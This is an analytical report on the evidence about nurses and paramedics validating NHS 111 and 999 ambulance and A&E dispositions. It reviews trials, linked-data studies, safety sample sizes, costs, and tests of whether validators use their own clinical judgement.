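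The trial covered Category C, the lowest of the three priorities at the time, which made up 16% of emergency calls in London and 18% in the West Midlands. The services still sent an ambulance to all these callers, because nobody knew whether it was safe not to. During selected four-hour sessions, call handlers also passed them to one of 16 nurses or 10 paramedics, who assessed them with decision-support software. If an ambulance seemed unnecessary, the caller could agree to cancel it. In the comparison sessions, callers got the usual response without this assessment.

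The researchers meant to allocate the sessions at random, but had to fit them around staff availability. Some call handlers were reluctant to transfer calls, and seem to have chosen which ones to pass on. The 611 callers in the comparison group were on average about five years older than the 635 whom a nurse or paramedic assessed, and more of them had fallen or had an accident.

The nurses and paramedics decided that 330 of the 635 callers (52%) did not need an emergency ambulance. Nurses decided this in 58% of their calls and paramedics in 44%. Hospitals later admitted 30 of the 330 patients (about 9%), compared with about 15% of those who seemed to need an ambulance. An admission doesn't prove the decision was wrong, since a patient may need a hospital bed and still get there safely by car. But Dale and colleagues thought the figure was high enough to raise concerns about safety, and the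 later paper covers these patients in detail.

Only 58 of the 330 patients had their ambulance cancelled, partly because crews often arrived before the telephone assessment had finished. The trial therefore tested the clinicians' judgement but provided little evidence about what happens to patients when no ambulance comes.

#### How the panel judged the decisions

An independent panel of two A&E consultants, two A&E nurses, two GPs and two paramedics reviewed the decisions. They worked separately, using ambulance, hospital and GP records, and did not know that in every case a nurse or paramedic had decided against an ambulance. They judged whether each patient would have come to harm without an emergency ambulance within 14 minutes.

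The panel reviewed 239 cases, and in 231 of them (96.7%) most members thought the patient would not have needed an ambulance. The panel split evenly on four cases, and a majority thought an ambulance was necessary in the other four. At least one member wanted an ambulance in 35 cases, but in 12 of these the only one who did was the same A&E consultant. When the panel reviewed those 35 cases again, there were only two patients for whom a majority wanted an ambulance both times. In neither case did most of the panel think the patient's life would have been at risk.

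The researchers also read transcripts of the four calls in which a majority had initially wanted an ambulance. In two of them, the caller had been told that an ambulance was on its way, so the clinician had probably entered the wrong decision into the software. One of these callers was an 83-year-old woman who had passed out and fallen, was very cold, and could not move because of pain high in her leg. The paramedic told her to wait for the crew, but the computer record listed her as not needing an ambulance.

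Dale and colleagues count these as correct decisions recorded wrongly. That is a fair judgement of the paramedic, but it is less reassuring about validation, because in a live service the recorded disposition determines whether an ambulance comes. This woman might have lain on the floor waiting for one that nobody had requested.

The paper is also inconsistent about which cases these were. Its summary attributes both of the twice-disputed cases to recording errors, but the case numbers in the results show that only one of them was a recording error. If the case numbers are right, the other was a man found on the floor of a residential home, conscious but not speaking. The nurse thought his own GP should see him first.

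#### What a panel of eight and 239 cases can show

The experts were not always consistent when they reviewed ten randomly chosen cases a second time. One A&E consultant repeated their earlier answer in 60% of the cases and the other in 40%, while the GPs and paramedics did so in at least 90%. If the "right" decision depends this much on who judges it and when, a small percentage of disputed cases is hard to interpret.

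The panel could not review another 91 cases, because the patient had not seen a GP or gone to A&E, or because the researchers could not get the records. Only 14% of these patients had gone to A&E, compared with 80% of those the panel reviewed, so they may well have been less ill. But they are also the patients most like a caller who accepts self-care advice today, and the study has almost no information on how they fared.

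Even if the panel had found no serious errors in 239 cases, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 80 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Dale and colleagues accepted that they could not rule out rare harm, and advised against widespread adoption before a full trial. Two of them, including Dale, had a financial interest in the company that trained the nurses and paramedics to use the software.

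### Passing 999 calls to NHS Direct nurses

*The costs and benefits of managing some low-priority 999 ambulance calls* (Turner, Snooks and colleagues, 2006) reports a later, larger trial in Greater Manchester, Wales and the area of the Two Shires ambulance service. The trial randomly assigned low-priority callers to an ordinary ambulance response or an offer to speak to a nurse. Most of the nurses worked for NHS Direct, but those in Greater Manchester sat in the ambulance control room. Unlike in the earlier trial, the services stood the ambulance down during the assessment, which made the trial closer to present-day validation.

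The nurses received 1,766 calls and returned 67% of them to the ambulance service. Only a quarter of the returned calls were for an emergency response. Many of the others were for patients who needed transport or help getting up from the floor.

The ambulance service in Greater Manchester learned of two patients who came to harm, out of 3,975 whose calls were passed to nurses in the trial and an earlier pilot. That is about 1 in 2,000, but most of the calls went back to the ambulance service, and the nurses resolved only 1,058 themselves. If both harmed patients were among those 1,058, the rate among people who went without an ambulance would be about 1 in 530. The count includes only harm that somebody reported, because the researchers could not follow patients through hospital.

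Callers in the nurse group returned 340 questionnaires. In one case, no ambulance came and the patient's broken hip went undetected for four days. Two other patients went to hospital after a second 999 call, one on the same day and one the next. Turner and colleagues did not class any of these as a serious adverse event, by which they meant a worse outcome than expected because of the change in how the service handled the call. The respondent in the hip case felt the patient had suffered unnecessarily, and four days with an undiagnosed hip fracture does seem to count as harm.

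#### What has changed since

Under the old standard, ambulances had to reach 95% of Category C patients within 14 minutes in towns and 19 minutes in rural areas, the same as for serious calls. The current standard for Category 3 is to reach 90% of patients within two hours. A patient who loses a Category 3 ambulance today therefore loses a much slower response than the panel had in mind when it considered a 14-minute limit.

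Validators should also find it easier to spot a dangerous history if they can see patient records, and to find the patient other care if they can book appointments.

In other ways the current task is harder. Both trials left out many of the more difficult calls. Dale's trial excluded children under two and callers whose language difficulties prevented an assessment. Turner and colleagues used dispatch codes agreed in advance and restricted hours, and enrolled only 13% of potentially eligible calls. NHS England now wants a clinician to speak to 95% of Category 3 and 4 callers. Neither trial included anything like an ETC disposition, where no ambulance is being sent but the patient may decide against going to hospital.

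### Clinicians and call handlers in Yorkshire and the Humber

More recent evidence comes from a University of Sheffield database that links NHS 111 calls in Yorkshire and the Humber to A&E attendances and hospital admissions. It can show what happened to patients after the call, which neither of the 999 trials could do reliably.

#### Adults

*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) followed 3.6 million calls about adults between 2013 and 2017. Of the callers with a self-care or primary care outcome, 10.5% went to a major A&E department within 48 hours. Hospitals admitted 37% of those who went, or 3.8% of everyone with such an outcome.

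This is not an error rate, because a GP may have sent some of these patients to hospital, as NHS 111 intended, and others may have got worse after a sound decision. The self-care group also includes people who hung up before hearing any recommendation.

Those people can make a large difference. *Use of emergency departments by children and young people following telephone triage* (Kumar, Husk and colleagues, 2024), a study of a year of calls from the same region, counted them separately. Only 2.3% of the children given home care advice went to an emergency department within 24 hours, compared with 18.2% of the adults in the broader self-care group within 48 hours. The differences in age and time limit explain some of the gap, but the adult figure is still a poor guide to how often self-care advice goes wrong.

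In 410 cases, families who had been advised to care for a child at home decided themselves to go to hospital, and 73% of those visits led to an admission or to care beyond the researchers' definition of "low acuity". The children who needed admission typically arrived four and a half hours after the call. Kumar and colleagues suggest that services audit these late arrivals, which would be a practical way for a 111 provider to look for calls that were wrongly downgraded.

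Lewis and colleagues found that clinicians recommended self-care more often and primary care less often than call handlers did, but the share of A&E visits that proved non-urgent hardly differed between the two groups. This gives little support to the idea that clinicians judge more accurately who needs A&E, although they point out that clinicians probably took the more complex calls.

#### Children

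The results for children are more favourable to clinicians. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) covers 972,221 calls about children under 16 made between February 2014 and March 2017. A clinician took part in 26.5% of them.

| Final recommendation | Clinician took part | Call handler only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 31% | 0.9% |
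| Primary care | 45% | 73% |
| A&E | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Ambulance | 2.4% | 5.3% |

The remaining calls ended in another service or with the caller hanging up. After adjustment for differences between callers, the odds of a self-care recommendation were 45 times as high when a clinician took part. The paper describes this as 45 times as likely, but based on the percentages in the table, it was about 33 times as likely.

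Sending more children home would be dangerous if clinicians were missing serious illness. The next table compares what happened to children who were given the same recommendation with or without a clinician taking part. A number below 1 means the event was less common when a clinician had taken part.

| Final recommendation | Odds of going to A&E within 48 hours | Odds of admission, among those who went | Odds of another admission within 7 days |
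|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Primary care | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| A&E | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

Children who stayed at home on a clinician's advice were less likely to be admitted later than those who stayed at home on a call handler's advice. This is encouraging because clinicians gave that advice to nearly a third of their callers, and call handlers to fewer than one in a hundred, so the clinicians' much larger group might have been expected to include more sick children. Among children sent to A&E, those sent by a clinician were more likely to need admission, which suggests that clinicians were better at identifying the children who needed to go.

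The odds ratio of 1.2 for admission after self-care advice is imprecise, as only 2,325 children went to A&E after such advice. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 1.8, so the odds of admission could have been anywhere from 20% lower to 80% higher after a clinician's advice.

#### Why the two groups are hard to compare

Callers did not reach a clinician at random. A call handler may have asked for help with a complicated case, or the software may have directed the caller to a clinician. A child who was unconscious or struggling to breathe would usually have got an ambulance straight from the call handler. Many of the clearest emergencies are therefore in the "call handler only" group, which makes clinicians look more willing to choose less urgent care than they are.

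Lewis and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, deprivation, time of call and the type of problem. But they sorted the problems into only five broad categories, and 55% of the calls fell into "mixed/unclear". A child with a mild fever could easily have ended up in the same category as a child with a fever and a stiff neck.

The results also don't separate out downgraded calls. The comparison uses the final recommendation, so a child whose A&E outcome was lowered by a nurse is counted the same way as one whose first outcome was to speak to a nurse. The 2025 study makes it more plausible that clinicians can safely send more children home, but it can't show how often a downgrade from an ambulance or A&E outcome is wrong.

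### Harm while waiting for the validator

The NHS Direct trial offers some evidence about delay. Turner and colleagues obtained ambulance crews' records for 1,552 of the calls that had gone to a nurse and looked for treatments that suggested an emergency. A faster response might have mattered for four patients, three of whom received aspirin for a possible heart problem and one of whom needed a breathing tube. The nurse had sent an emergency ambulance to all four, and it arrived within 15 minutes of the original call in three cases and within 20 minutes in the other.

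The same treatments appeared in seven of the 1,790 records from patients who had gone straight to an ambulance. So the first assessment had missed some serious illness in both groups, and the nurses did not cause those misses. They did add a delay, which was short in these cases.

With no national time limit, NHS 111 callers may wait much longer. The effect of that wait depends on what the validator decides. Suppose a nurse rings the man with back pain after 30 minutes, realises that he is bleeding internally and raises him to Category 2. At the average response time of February 2026, an ambulance would reach him about an hour after his first assessment. If nobody had rung, he might have waited two hours for a Category 3 ambulance, so validation would have helped him despite the delay. But if the nurse confirms Category 3, he has waited an extra 30 minutes and gained at most some advice.

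In the worked example's invented service, 280 of the 800 ambulance callers who spoke to a clinician kept a Category 3 or 4 disposition. Each got an ambulance later than they would have without validation, unless a clinician had answered their call from the start. Most would come to no lasting harm, but some would be in pain for longer. In the NHS Direct trial, 3% of the patients with crew records needed pain relief, and several callers complained about being asked more questions while someone lay on the floor or was in severe pain.

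Some callers never receive the call-back. Lewis and colleagues excluded 2,303 calls about children (0.24% of calls) because the final recommendation was to speak to a clinician but there was no sign that the conversation took place. Some of these conversations may have happened without being recorded. Even so, the results leave out the children for whom a failed call-back would matter most.

Investigations of individual deaths can explain how a queue or call-back failed. To estimate the rate of harm, researchers would also need to know how many similar callers waited just as long and came to no harm. NHS England's published counts do not link waiting times to patient outcomes.

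### Harm to patients waiting for an ambulance

Leaving every ambulance disposition unchanged also has a less visible drawback. Turner and colleagues reported that transferring calls to nurses in Greater Manchester cut the average ambulance time per low-priority call from 50 minutes to 32. Over 100 calls, that would free about 30 hours of ambulance time.

Downgrading a call can free a crew to go to someone having a stroke or a heart attack, so a service could make an occasional wrong downgrade and still prevent more harm than it causes. This depends on how busy the service is. An extra ambulance may stand idle on a quiet morning, but on a winter evening when Category 2 patients are waiting, it could go straight to one of them. The argument applies much less to ETC dispositions, because lowering one frees no ambulance and at most leaves a little more room in A&E.

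No reliable estimate compares the number of patients harmed by downgrades and delays with the number who avoided harm because an ambulance reached them sooner. The claim that validation saves lives by freeing ambulances is therefore plausible but unproven.

### How many calls would a safety study need?

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 downgrades leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* downgraded calls is:

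1 − 0.999^*n*

A study would need about 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of harm. Dale's panel reviewed 239, which would have given it only a 21% chance, so a study of that size would usually find no harm even if the harm was real.

Finding one case is also much easier than proving the downgrade caused it. Some patients become seriously ill whatever the clinician decides, so researchers need to compare them with a similar group who kept their first disposition. The table shows how many patients each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting one extra case per 1,000, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

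| Rate with the first disposition | Rate after a downgrade | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 | about 163,000 |

The second row is larger because one extra case is harder to notice when the outcome is already common. Hospital admissions are therefore a poor way to detect rare harm, unless researchers can separate avoidable admissions from the others. Deaths and intensive care admissions are rarer and more clearly serious, but counting only these would miss the patient with the broken hip.

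The invented service, which downgraded 1,000 calls in a month, would reach 2,995 in three months but would need almost two years to reach 23,500. Several services together could reach 23,500 much faster, and researchers have already linked millions of calls to hospital records in the Yorkshire and Humber database.

To judge whether patients are safe, researchers would need each call's first disposition, the validator's decision and the time of both, linked to deaths, admissions and repeat calls. The closest existing work, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, did not cover Category 3, Category 4 or ETC dispositions.

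Choosing the comparison group would be the hardest part. Validators tend to keep the ambulance for sicker patients, so comparing downgraded callers with those who kept their ambulance would make downgrading look safer than it is. It would be better to compare all callers with an eligible disposition when a validator was free with similar callers when none was, whatever their final disposition. That comparison would also pick up harm from waiting. Researchers would have to allow for ambulances also being slower to arrive when the service is busy.

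## Does validation reduce ambulance journeys and A&E attendances?

Validation probably reduces both ambulance journeys and A&E attendances, but by much less than the number of downgrades. Many callers whose outcomes are downgraded would not have gone to A&E anyway, and others still go. No published study seems to have compared A&E attendance among similar Category 3, Category 4 or ETC callers with and without validation, so any estimate of the reduction has to be based on what callers do after other kinds of NHS 111 advice.

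### What callers do after the call

Lewis and colleagues' Yorkshire study of adult callers also shows what people did after receiving more urgent advice. The table again covers visits to a major A&E department within 48 hours.

| Outcome of the call | Went to A&E | Admitted, among those who went | Non-urgent, among those who went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 69.7% | 50.9% | 5.2% |
| Attend A&E | 68.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
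| Primary care or self-care | 10.5% | 36.7% | 11.7% |

Nearly a third of people advised to attend A&E did not go to a major department. Some may have gone to an urgent treatment centre, which the study did not count, while others may have felt better or thought the advice too cautious. Among callers with a primary care outcome, 15% of those given a one-hour deadline went to A&E, compared with 3% of those given a 24-hour deadline.

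Callers in London seem to follow the advice less often. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, looked at the next service each caller used. Of those advised to attend an emergency department, 42% went there next, 15% used an out-of-hours GP and 34% used no service that the linked records covered. Those records left out daytime GP appointments, and two-thirds of the call records did not include the advice, so the 42% is less reliable than the Yorkshire figure.

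The first service a caller uses after NHS 111 can also be a poor guide to where they end up. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* (Pilbery, Smith and colleagues, 2024) followed 56,102 calls from 2021 about patients in the Bradford area who had a primary care outcome. About 7% went to A&E next and 1% rang 999. Within 72 hours, though, 17% had been to A&E, and about two in five of those had contacted primary care first. A GP had probably assessed some of these patients and sent them on to A&E, which may have been the right care but did not avoid an attendance.

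### From 1,000 downgrades to attendances avoided

Suppose NHS Pathways directs 1,000 adults to a hospital A&E, and validators send all of them to primary care instead. The next table applies the Yorkshire and Bradford rates to this group.

| Step | Callers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Downgraded | 1,000 | All move from A&E to primary care |
| Would have gone to A&E without validation | 686 | They behave like Yorkshire adults with advice to attend A&E |
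| Still go to A&E within 72 hours | 166 | They behave like Bradford callers with a primary care outcome |
| Attendances avoided | 520 | 686 − 166 |

Of the 166 who still go to A&E, about 68 go straight there and 41 go directly after a primary care contact. The other 57 take a longer route, which may include a 999 call or several appointments.

The figure of 520 is probably too high, because validators tend to downgrade the milder cases, and people with milder symptoms may have been less likely to go to A&E anyway. But these callers are probably sicker than most people NHS 111 sends to a GP, since one of their answers triggered an emergency outcome. So more than 166 of them might end up in hospital. The table below shows the number of attendances avoided under different assumptions. The 25% is invented, and the 8.5% is the Yorkshire rate for primary care outcomes.

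| Would have gone without validation | 8.5% still go | 16.6% still go | 25% still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.6% (Yorkshire) | 601 | 520 | 436 |
| 42% (London) | 335 | 254 | 170 |

Cancelling an ambulance has a different effect. Suppose validators cancel 1,000 ambulances, sending 400 of the callers to A&E by their own means and the other 600 to primary care. At the Yorkshire rate, 697 of the 1,000 callers would have reached A&E if the ambulances had gone out. After validation, about 274 of those sent to A&E and 100 of those sent to primary care still go, so validation avoids about 323 attendances.

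Validation reduces the ambulance service's workload more than the hospital's. The service sends nearly 1,000 fewer ambulances and makes up to 697 fewer journeys to A&E, minus any for callers who ring 999 later. The true reduction in journeys is probably smaller, because the Yorkshire rate includes life-threatening calls, whose patients are more likely to need hospital than those in Categories 3 and 4.

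### Does speaking to a clinician keep people away from A&E?

These examples assume that people follow a validator's advice about as often as a call handler's, but they may follow it more often. Egan and colleagues (2020) analysed 16.6 million calls from across England between 2015 and 2017. According to a BMJ press release, 779 of every 1,000 callers were advised to do something other than seek emergency care, but 83 of those 779 went to an emergency department within 24 hours. Another service could have dealt with 42 of the 83. Callers were less likely to go against the advice if they had spoken to a clinician or if appointments at their GP practice were relatively easy to get. People may therefore be less likely to follow a validator's advice to see a GP where appointments are scarce.

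The Health Foundation, a health research charity, found that the effect of GP review on A&E visits depended on the type of department. It studied out-of-hours calls about children in three London boroughs between July 2013 and February 2015, comparing 7,458 children whose cases a GP reviewed with 2,898 whose families were advised, without a GP review, to manage at home. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it found that children in the GP group were about 14% less likely to go to any kind of A&E within ten hours. They were 68% less likely to go to a minor injury unit, but the study found no sign of an effect on visits to major departments.

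One explanation is that a GP can reassure parents who would otherwise have gone to a minor injury unit, while very worried parents go to a major department whatever the GP says. Wolters, Robinson and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary in their preprint of this analysis, *Predictors of emergency department attendance following NHS 111 calls*. The comparison differs from validation because the families without a GP review had already been told that they could stay at home. A GP might make more difference to parents whom a call handler has just told to go to A&E.

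A 2025 study of children by Lewis and colleagues also found lower A&E attendance when a clinician had taken part in the call. Within 48 hours, 15% of these children had gone to a major A&E, compared with 22% when only a call handler had taken part. Among the adults in the 2021 study, the difference was less than one percentage point (20.9% and 21.7%). Clinicians and call handlers dealt with different callers in both studies, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the clinician.

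A related problem in the 2025 research on second assessments by urgent care clinicians is that patients may go to A&E because they were told to, so their attendance doesn't prove that the clinician was right. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* reports that 46% of patients whom a clinician judged to need care within two hours went to an emergency department within 24 hours, compared with 21% of patients given the same level of urgency at the first triage. Clinicians may have been better at recognising who needed hospital, but the patients had also heard the clinician's advice last.

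### Why more 999 calls now end by telephone

Ambulance services resolve far more incidents by telephone than they did three years ago. *Quarterly National Ambulance Data Report* (Hearnshaw, 2026) gives the annual totals for England used to calculate the changes below.

| Result of the incident | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by telephone | 978,000 | 1,786,000 | +83% |
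| Crew attended but took the patient nowhere | 2,576,000 | 2,762,000 | +7% |
| Taken to an emergency department | 4,167,000 | 4,624,000 | +11% |
| Taken somewhere else | 379,000 | 433,000 | +14% |
| All incidents | 8,100,000 | 9,604,000 | +19% |

The share of incidents that ended with a journey to an emergency department fell from 51% to 48%, but the number of journeys still rose by 457,000. Telephone assessment may have prevented a larger rise. More people may also have rung about minor problems that would not have led to a hospital journey in 2023 either. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

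Telephone closures are an even weaker guide to validation in NHS 111. If a 111 validator cancels an ambulance before the request reaches the ambulance service, the control room has no incident to close. Such cancellations would therefore tend to reduce the total number of incidents rather than add to telephone closures. The closures also include Category 5 calls, which fall outside validation.

Hot weather affected the most recent figures. Telephone closures reached a record 5,479 a day, or 20.2% of all outcomes, in June 2026, the second hottest June on record. They made up nearly a quarter of outcomes on the hottest day. Hearnshaw suggests that services sent crews to the more serious incidents and passed less serious heat-related problems to clinicians on the telephone. A busy service may therefore close more calls by telephone partly because it has fewer ambulances free to send.

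### The cost of an avoided attendance

#### Clinicians' time

Suppose a validation takes 12 minutes and clinicians downgrade 73% of the calls they review, as the GPs in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough did. To produce 1,000 downgrades, they would have to review about 1,370 calls. This would take 274 hours, or 32 minutes for each of the 520 attendances avoided in the first example. The clinicians would also have less time for other call-backs.

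The Cambridgeshire GPs cost about £28 for each call they reviewed. At that price, and with 16.6% still going to A&E, each avoided attendance would cost £74 under the Yorkshire assumptions and £152 under the London ones, more than the study's estimated saving of £49. Figures in the BMJ press release imply a similar saving of about £52 per visit, based on a total cost of £500 million for 9.7 million visits that ended in no treatment or only advice.

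These prices are roughly a decade old, and nurses and paramedics usually cost less than GPs, so the calculation doesn't show whether validation pays for itself today. Not all of the saving is cash, because an A&E department with one fewer patient still has to pay its staff. The financial case is probably stronger for ambulance calls, where a downgrade also frees a crew.

#### Work for general practice

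If the 1,000 downgraded callers behaved like those in Bradford, 476 would contact primary care before any other service, and about 117 of them would have a second primary care contact straight afterwards. This is at least 593 primary care contacts, compared with 520 avoided attendances. Some of these callers would have seen a GP even without validation, so not all of these contacts would be additional.

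General practice in Bradford was already struggling to keep up. Only 58% of first contacts with primary care happened within the time NHS 111 had specified, and only 37% did when the limit was one hour. Of all callers, 39% had no recorded health care contact in the next 72 hours. Some had presumably recovered, but others may have given up trying to get an appointment. The study took place partly during a COVID-19 lockdown, so access may be different now.

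Older research on patients asking their GP practice for a same-day appointment found a similar shift in workload. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage of patients*, a trial protocol, cites earlier studies in which telephone triage cut GPs' immediate workload by around 40%, but return consultations later rose by 30% to 50%.

#### Economic evaluations

No full economic evaluation of NHS 111 validation seems to exist. In their 2025 study of children, Lewis and colleagues say a cost-benefit analysis would be useful, to weigh savings in urgent and emergency care against the cost and availability of clinicians.

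The most similar evaluations come from general practice. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK*, a review of 20 studies, describes a study that compared telephone triage by a GP or a nurse with usual care for same-day requests. Care cost about £75 per patient in every group, even though patients in the triage groups had more contacts. In another study, triage by NHS Direct cost £2.88 more per patient than triage by the practice's own nurses, largely because of differences in follow-up. Neither study included the cost of an ambulance.

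### Does NHS 111 make A&E crowding worse?

*Is NHS 111 making Emergency Department overcrowding worse?* (Marshall, 2026) reports that many emergency doctors fear the service is adding to overcrowding by sending too many people to hospitals that already treat patients in corridors. Some departments see over 150 more patients a day than they were designed for.

Callers given an emergency outcome by NHS 111 may account for about 11% of A&E attendances. About 26% of NHS 111 calls end in an ambulance referral or an ETC disposition, which would be around 4.6 million of the 17.6 million dispositions in 2025/26. If 69% of those callers went to A&E, they would make up about 3.2 million of the 28.2 million attendances that Hearnshaw reports for the year to June 2026. This is a rough upper limit on the attendances that NHS 111 causes through these outcomes, because many of the callers would have gone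 to A&E anyway.

*Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) studied adults in Bradford who rang NHS 111 between January 2022 and June 2023. Of those who completed triage, 21% went to an emergency department within 72 hours, compared with 7% of those who hung up before speaking to a call handler. The difference could mean that NHS 111 sends people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home. But the people who hung up may have been less ill, and some may have used NHS 111 Online instead.

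Defenders of NHS 111 can answer the doctors' criticism by pointing out that 85% of the attendances by triaged callers were "non-avoidable", which the study defined as involving tests, treatment or a referral that needed the facilities of a major department. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* is less favourable. Where emergency departments recorded an urgency level on arrival, they put 38% of patients in the two lowest levels, considered suitable for an urgent treatment centre or minor injuries unit. The two studies covered different callers, but the definition of "non-avoidable" probably also contributes to the difference. A patient who looks well on arrival may still have a blood test, and would then count as low urgency in one study and as a non-avoidable attendance in the other.

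Corridor care also depends on how quickly patients leave A&E for a hospital bed. In June 2026, 1,649 patients a day waited at least 12 hours for a bed after doctors had decided to admit them, up from 1,289 a year earlier. Validation can do little for these patients, because they need to be in hospital. In the Yorkshire study, hospitals admitted about one in six of the people who went to A&E on NHS 111's advice, and callers whom validators downgrade are probably even less likely to need a bed. Redirecting these callers could shorten the queue to see a doctor, but it would free few beds for the patients in the corridor.

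## Are validators using their own judgement?

Validators are probably using their own judgement, at least in part. In the largest relevant study, nurses were better than the first triage at identifying the patients who later needed hospital care, which they could not have done by changing outcomes at random. But the nurses also had a second computer program to guide them, and the study can't separate the effect of their judgement from that of the program's recommendations. The study also did not cover Category 3, Category 4 or ETC dispositions.

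A validator uses their own judgement if they form a view from the patient's case that could have differed from the software's, and that view decides the outcome. They can do this without changing the outcome. For example, a nurse uses her judgement if she confirms the ambulance for the man with back pain because she finds that he takes a blood thinner. If she instead works through another program and accepts whatever it recommends, she may cancel the ambulance without using much judgement. If she thinks he needs an ambulance but a local rule makes her send a taxi, she has made a judgement, but the rule decides the outcome.

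### Why a changed outcome can mislead

There are good reasons to expect validators to use their own judgement. They raise some outcomes and lower others, they can ask questions that are not on the call handler's screen, and they may know that the nearest urgent treatment centre has no X-ray on a Sunday. For *Safety, Appropriateness and Acceptability of Ambulance Telephone Advice*, Coster (2022) interviewed staff at East Midlands Ambulance Service, where nurses and paramedics ring back low-priority 999 callers. These clinicians described themselves as autonomous practitioners who could go beyond a script, give advice from their own knowledge and send a faster response if they were worried.

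However, outcomes could also change often for other reasons.

Validation may replace NHS Pathways with a second program. If that program is less cautious, the nurse will lower the urgency of many outcomes just by following it. In the older NHS Direct comparison, the share of identical scenarios that nurses sent to A&E was twice as high with one program as with another.

Validators may also downgrade outcomes because the service expects it. A manager may praise nurses who close calls, or a nurse may know that 30 ambulances are queuing outside the hospital. The nurse might then lower outcomes that she would have confirmed on a quieter day.

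A clinician may also agree with the software about the patient but accept more risk. Suppose she thinks that missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as sending an unnecessary ambulance. She should cancel the ambulance when the chance that the patient needs it is below:

1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* at 50, the nurse cancels the ambulance when the caller's chance of needing it is below about 2%. A colleague who sets *k* at 200 cancels only below 0.5%. If both put the chance at 1%, the nurse cancels the ambulance and her colleague sends it, although they agree about the illness. The nurse's decision reflects her judgement about acceptable risk, and she may not have noticed anything about the patient that the software missed.

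### Two validators with the same downgrade rate

Suppose two validators each review the same 1,000 ambulance dispositions, and 200 of the patients need an ambulance. Each downgrades 600 calls. One chooses them at random, and the other assesses each patient carefully.

| | Random validator | Careful validator |
|---|---|---|
| Calls downgraded | 600 | 600 |
| Downgraded patients who needed an ambulance | 120 (20%) | 20 (3%) |
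| Calls upheld | 400 | 400 |
| Upheld patients who needed an ambulance | 80 (20%) | 180 (45%) |

The two validators each downgrade 60% of cases and save 600 ambulances, so they would look identical in NHS England's counts. But the random validator leaves 120 people without an ambulance they needed, six times as many as the careful one.

Counting upgrades as well would not help much, because a validator can also upgrade calls at random. In the 2023 study of urgent care nurses, shuffling the nurses' decisions among callers produced almost the same shares of upgrades and downgrades as the real decisions.

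### How to tell them apart

#### Follow both groups of patients

The clearest difference in the table is between patients whose ambulance the validator kept and those whose ambulance the validator removed. With the random validator, both groups are equally likely to need an ambulance. With the careful validator, patients who kept their ambulance are 13.5 times as likely to need one as patients who didn't (45% against 3.3%).

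A study that follows only the downgraded patients can miss this difference. Coster linked hospital and death records to 2,521 calls that East Midlands Ambulance Service had closed with telephone advice. Within three days, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the patients had been admitted to hospital, depending on the assumptions, and between 0.06% and 0.24% had died. These low rates are reassuring about safety, but the callers may have been at such low risk to begin with that validators deciding at random would have had good results too. Testing the clinicians' judgement would also require the outcomes of similar callers they sent an ambulance to.

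Even a large difference between the groups would not show whether the clinician or her software had done the sorting. To find out, researchers need to record the software's recommendation and the clinician's final decision separately. A Dutch study of people who rang out-of-hours services with chest discomfort compared both the software's urgency level and the nurse's final one, including cases where she had overruled the software, with the eventual diagnosis (Medical Xpress, 2020). Of 2,023 callers, 227 had a heart attack or a closely related condition and 58 had another life-threatening problem. The software performed poorly on both safety and efficiency, so a nurse who always followed it would have repeated its mistakes.

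Validation often involves two programs, so researchers would have to record the recommendation of the validator's own software as well as the NHS Pathways disposition and the validator's decision. If patients fared better when validators departed from their own software than when its recommendation stood in similar cases, that would be good evidence of judgement.

#### Give several validators the same calls

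Researchers can also ask several validators to decide on the same recorded calls. Two validators who each downgraded 60% of calls at random would agree on 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²). Two careful validators like the one in the table would agree on about 65%, if their mistakes were independent. Real clinicians would probably agree more often than that, because the same callers would worry them both.

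High agreement does not prove that validators are using their own judgement, because two nurses who both follow the same program might agree on nearly every call. A panel therefore also has to judge whether the decisions were right.

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) provides a model for that step. A panel of 24 physicians assessed 1,294 randomly selected recordings from two Danish out-of-hours services. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of calls taken by GPs, 6.1% by doctors from other specialties and 3.7% by nurses using decision-support software. The nurses sent more patients to unnecessarily urgent care than the GPs did. Giving clinicians more freedom from software may therefore not make their decisions safer, although the comparison can't separate the effect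 of the software from that of being a nurse.

Someone listening to a recording can't ask the patient anything. An actor who plays the patient and answers each validator's questions would better test whether the validator thinks to ask about a blood thinner.

#### Change one clinical detail

The third test gives validators two cases that differ in one detail, preferably one the software does not ask about. If they keep the ambulance for a man who takes a blood thinner and cancel it for an otherwise identical man who does not, they are responding to the patient.

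Existing records provide a weaker version of this test. The urgent care nurses more often raised the urgency of calls about chest pain and lowered it for calls about earache, as one would hope. But their software includes questions about symptoms too, so a nurse who followed it closely could have produced the same pattern.

The table shows what each test would find if a single explanation accounted for all the changes.

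| Explanation | Are upheld patients sicker than downgraded ones? | Do validators agree on the same calls? | Do they respond to details outside the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | No | Only by chance | No |
| A second program decides | Yes, if the program is good | Nearly always | No |
| More risk accepted, with no new view of the patient | Yes, but the sorting is no better than the software's | If they accept similar risks | No |
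| Own clinical judgement | Yes, if the judgement is good | Often | Yes |

In practice, several explanations may apply to the same nurse on the same shift.

### What hospital records show about nurses' decisions

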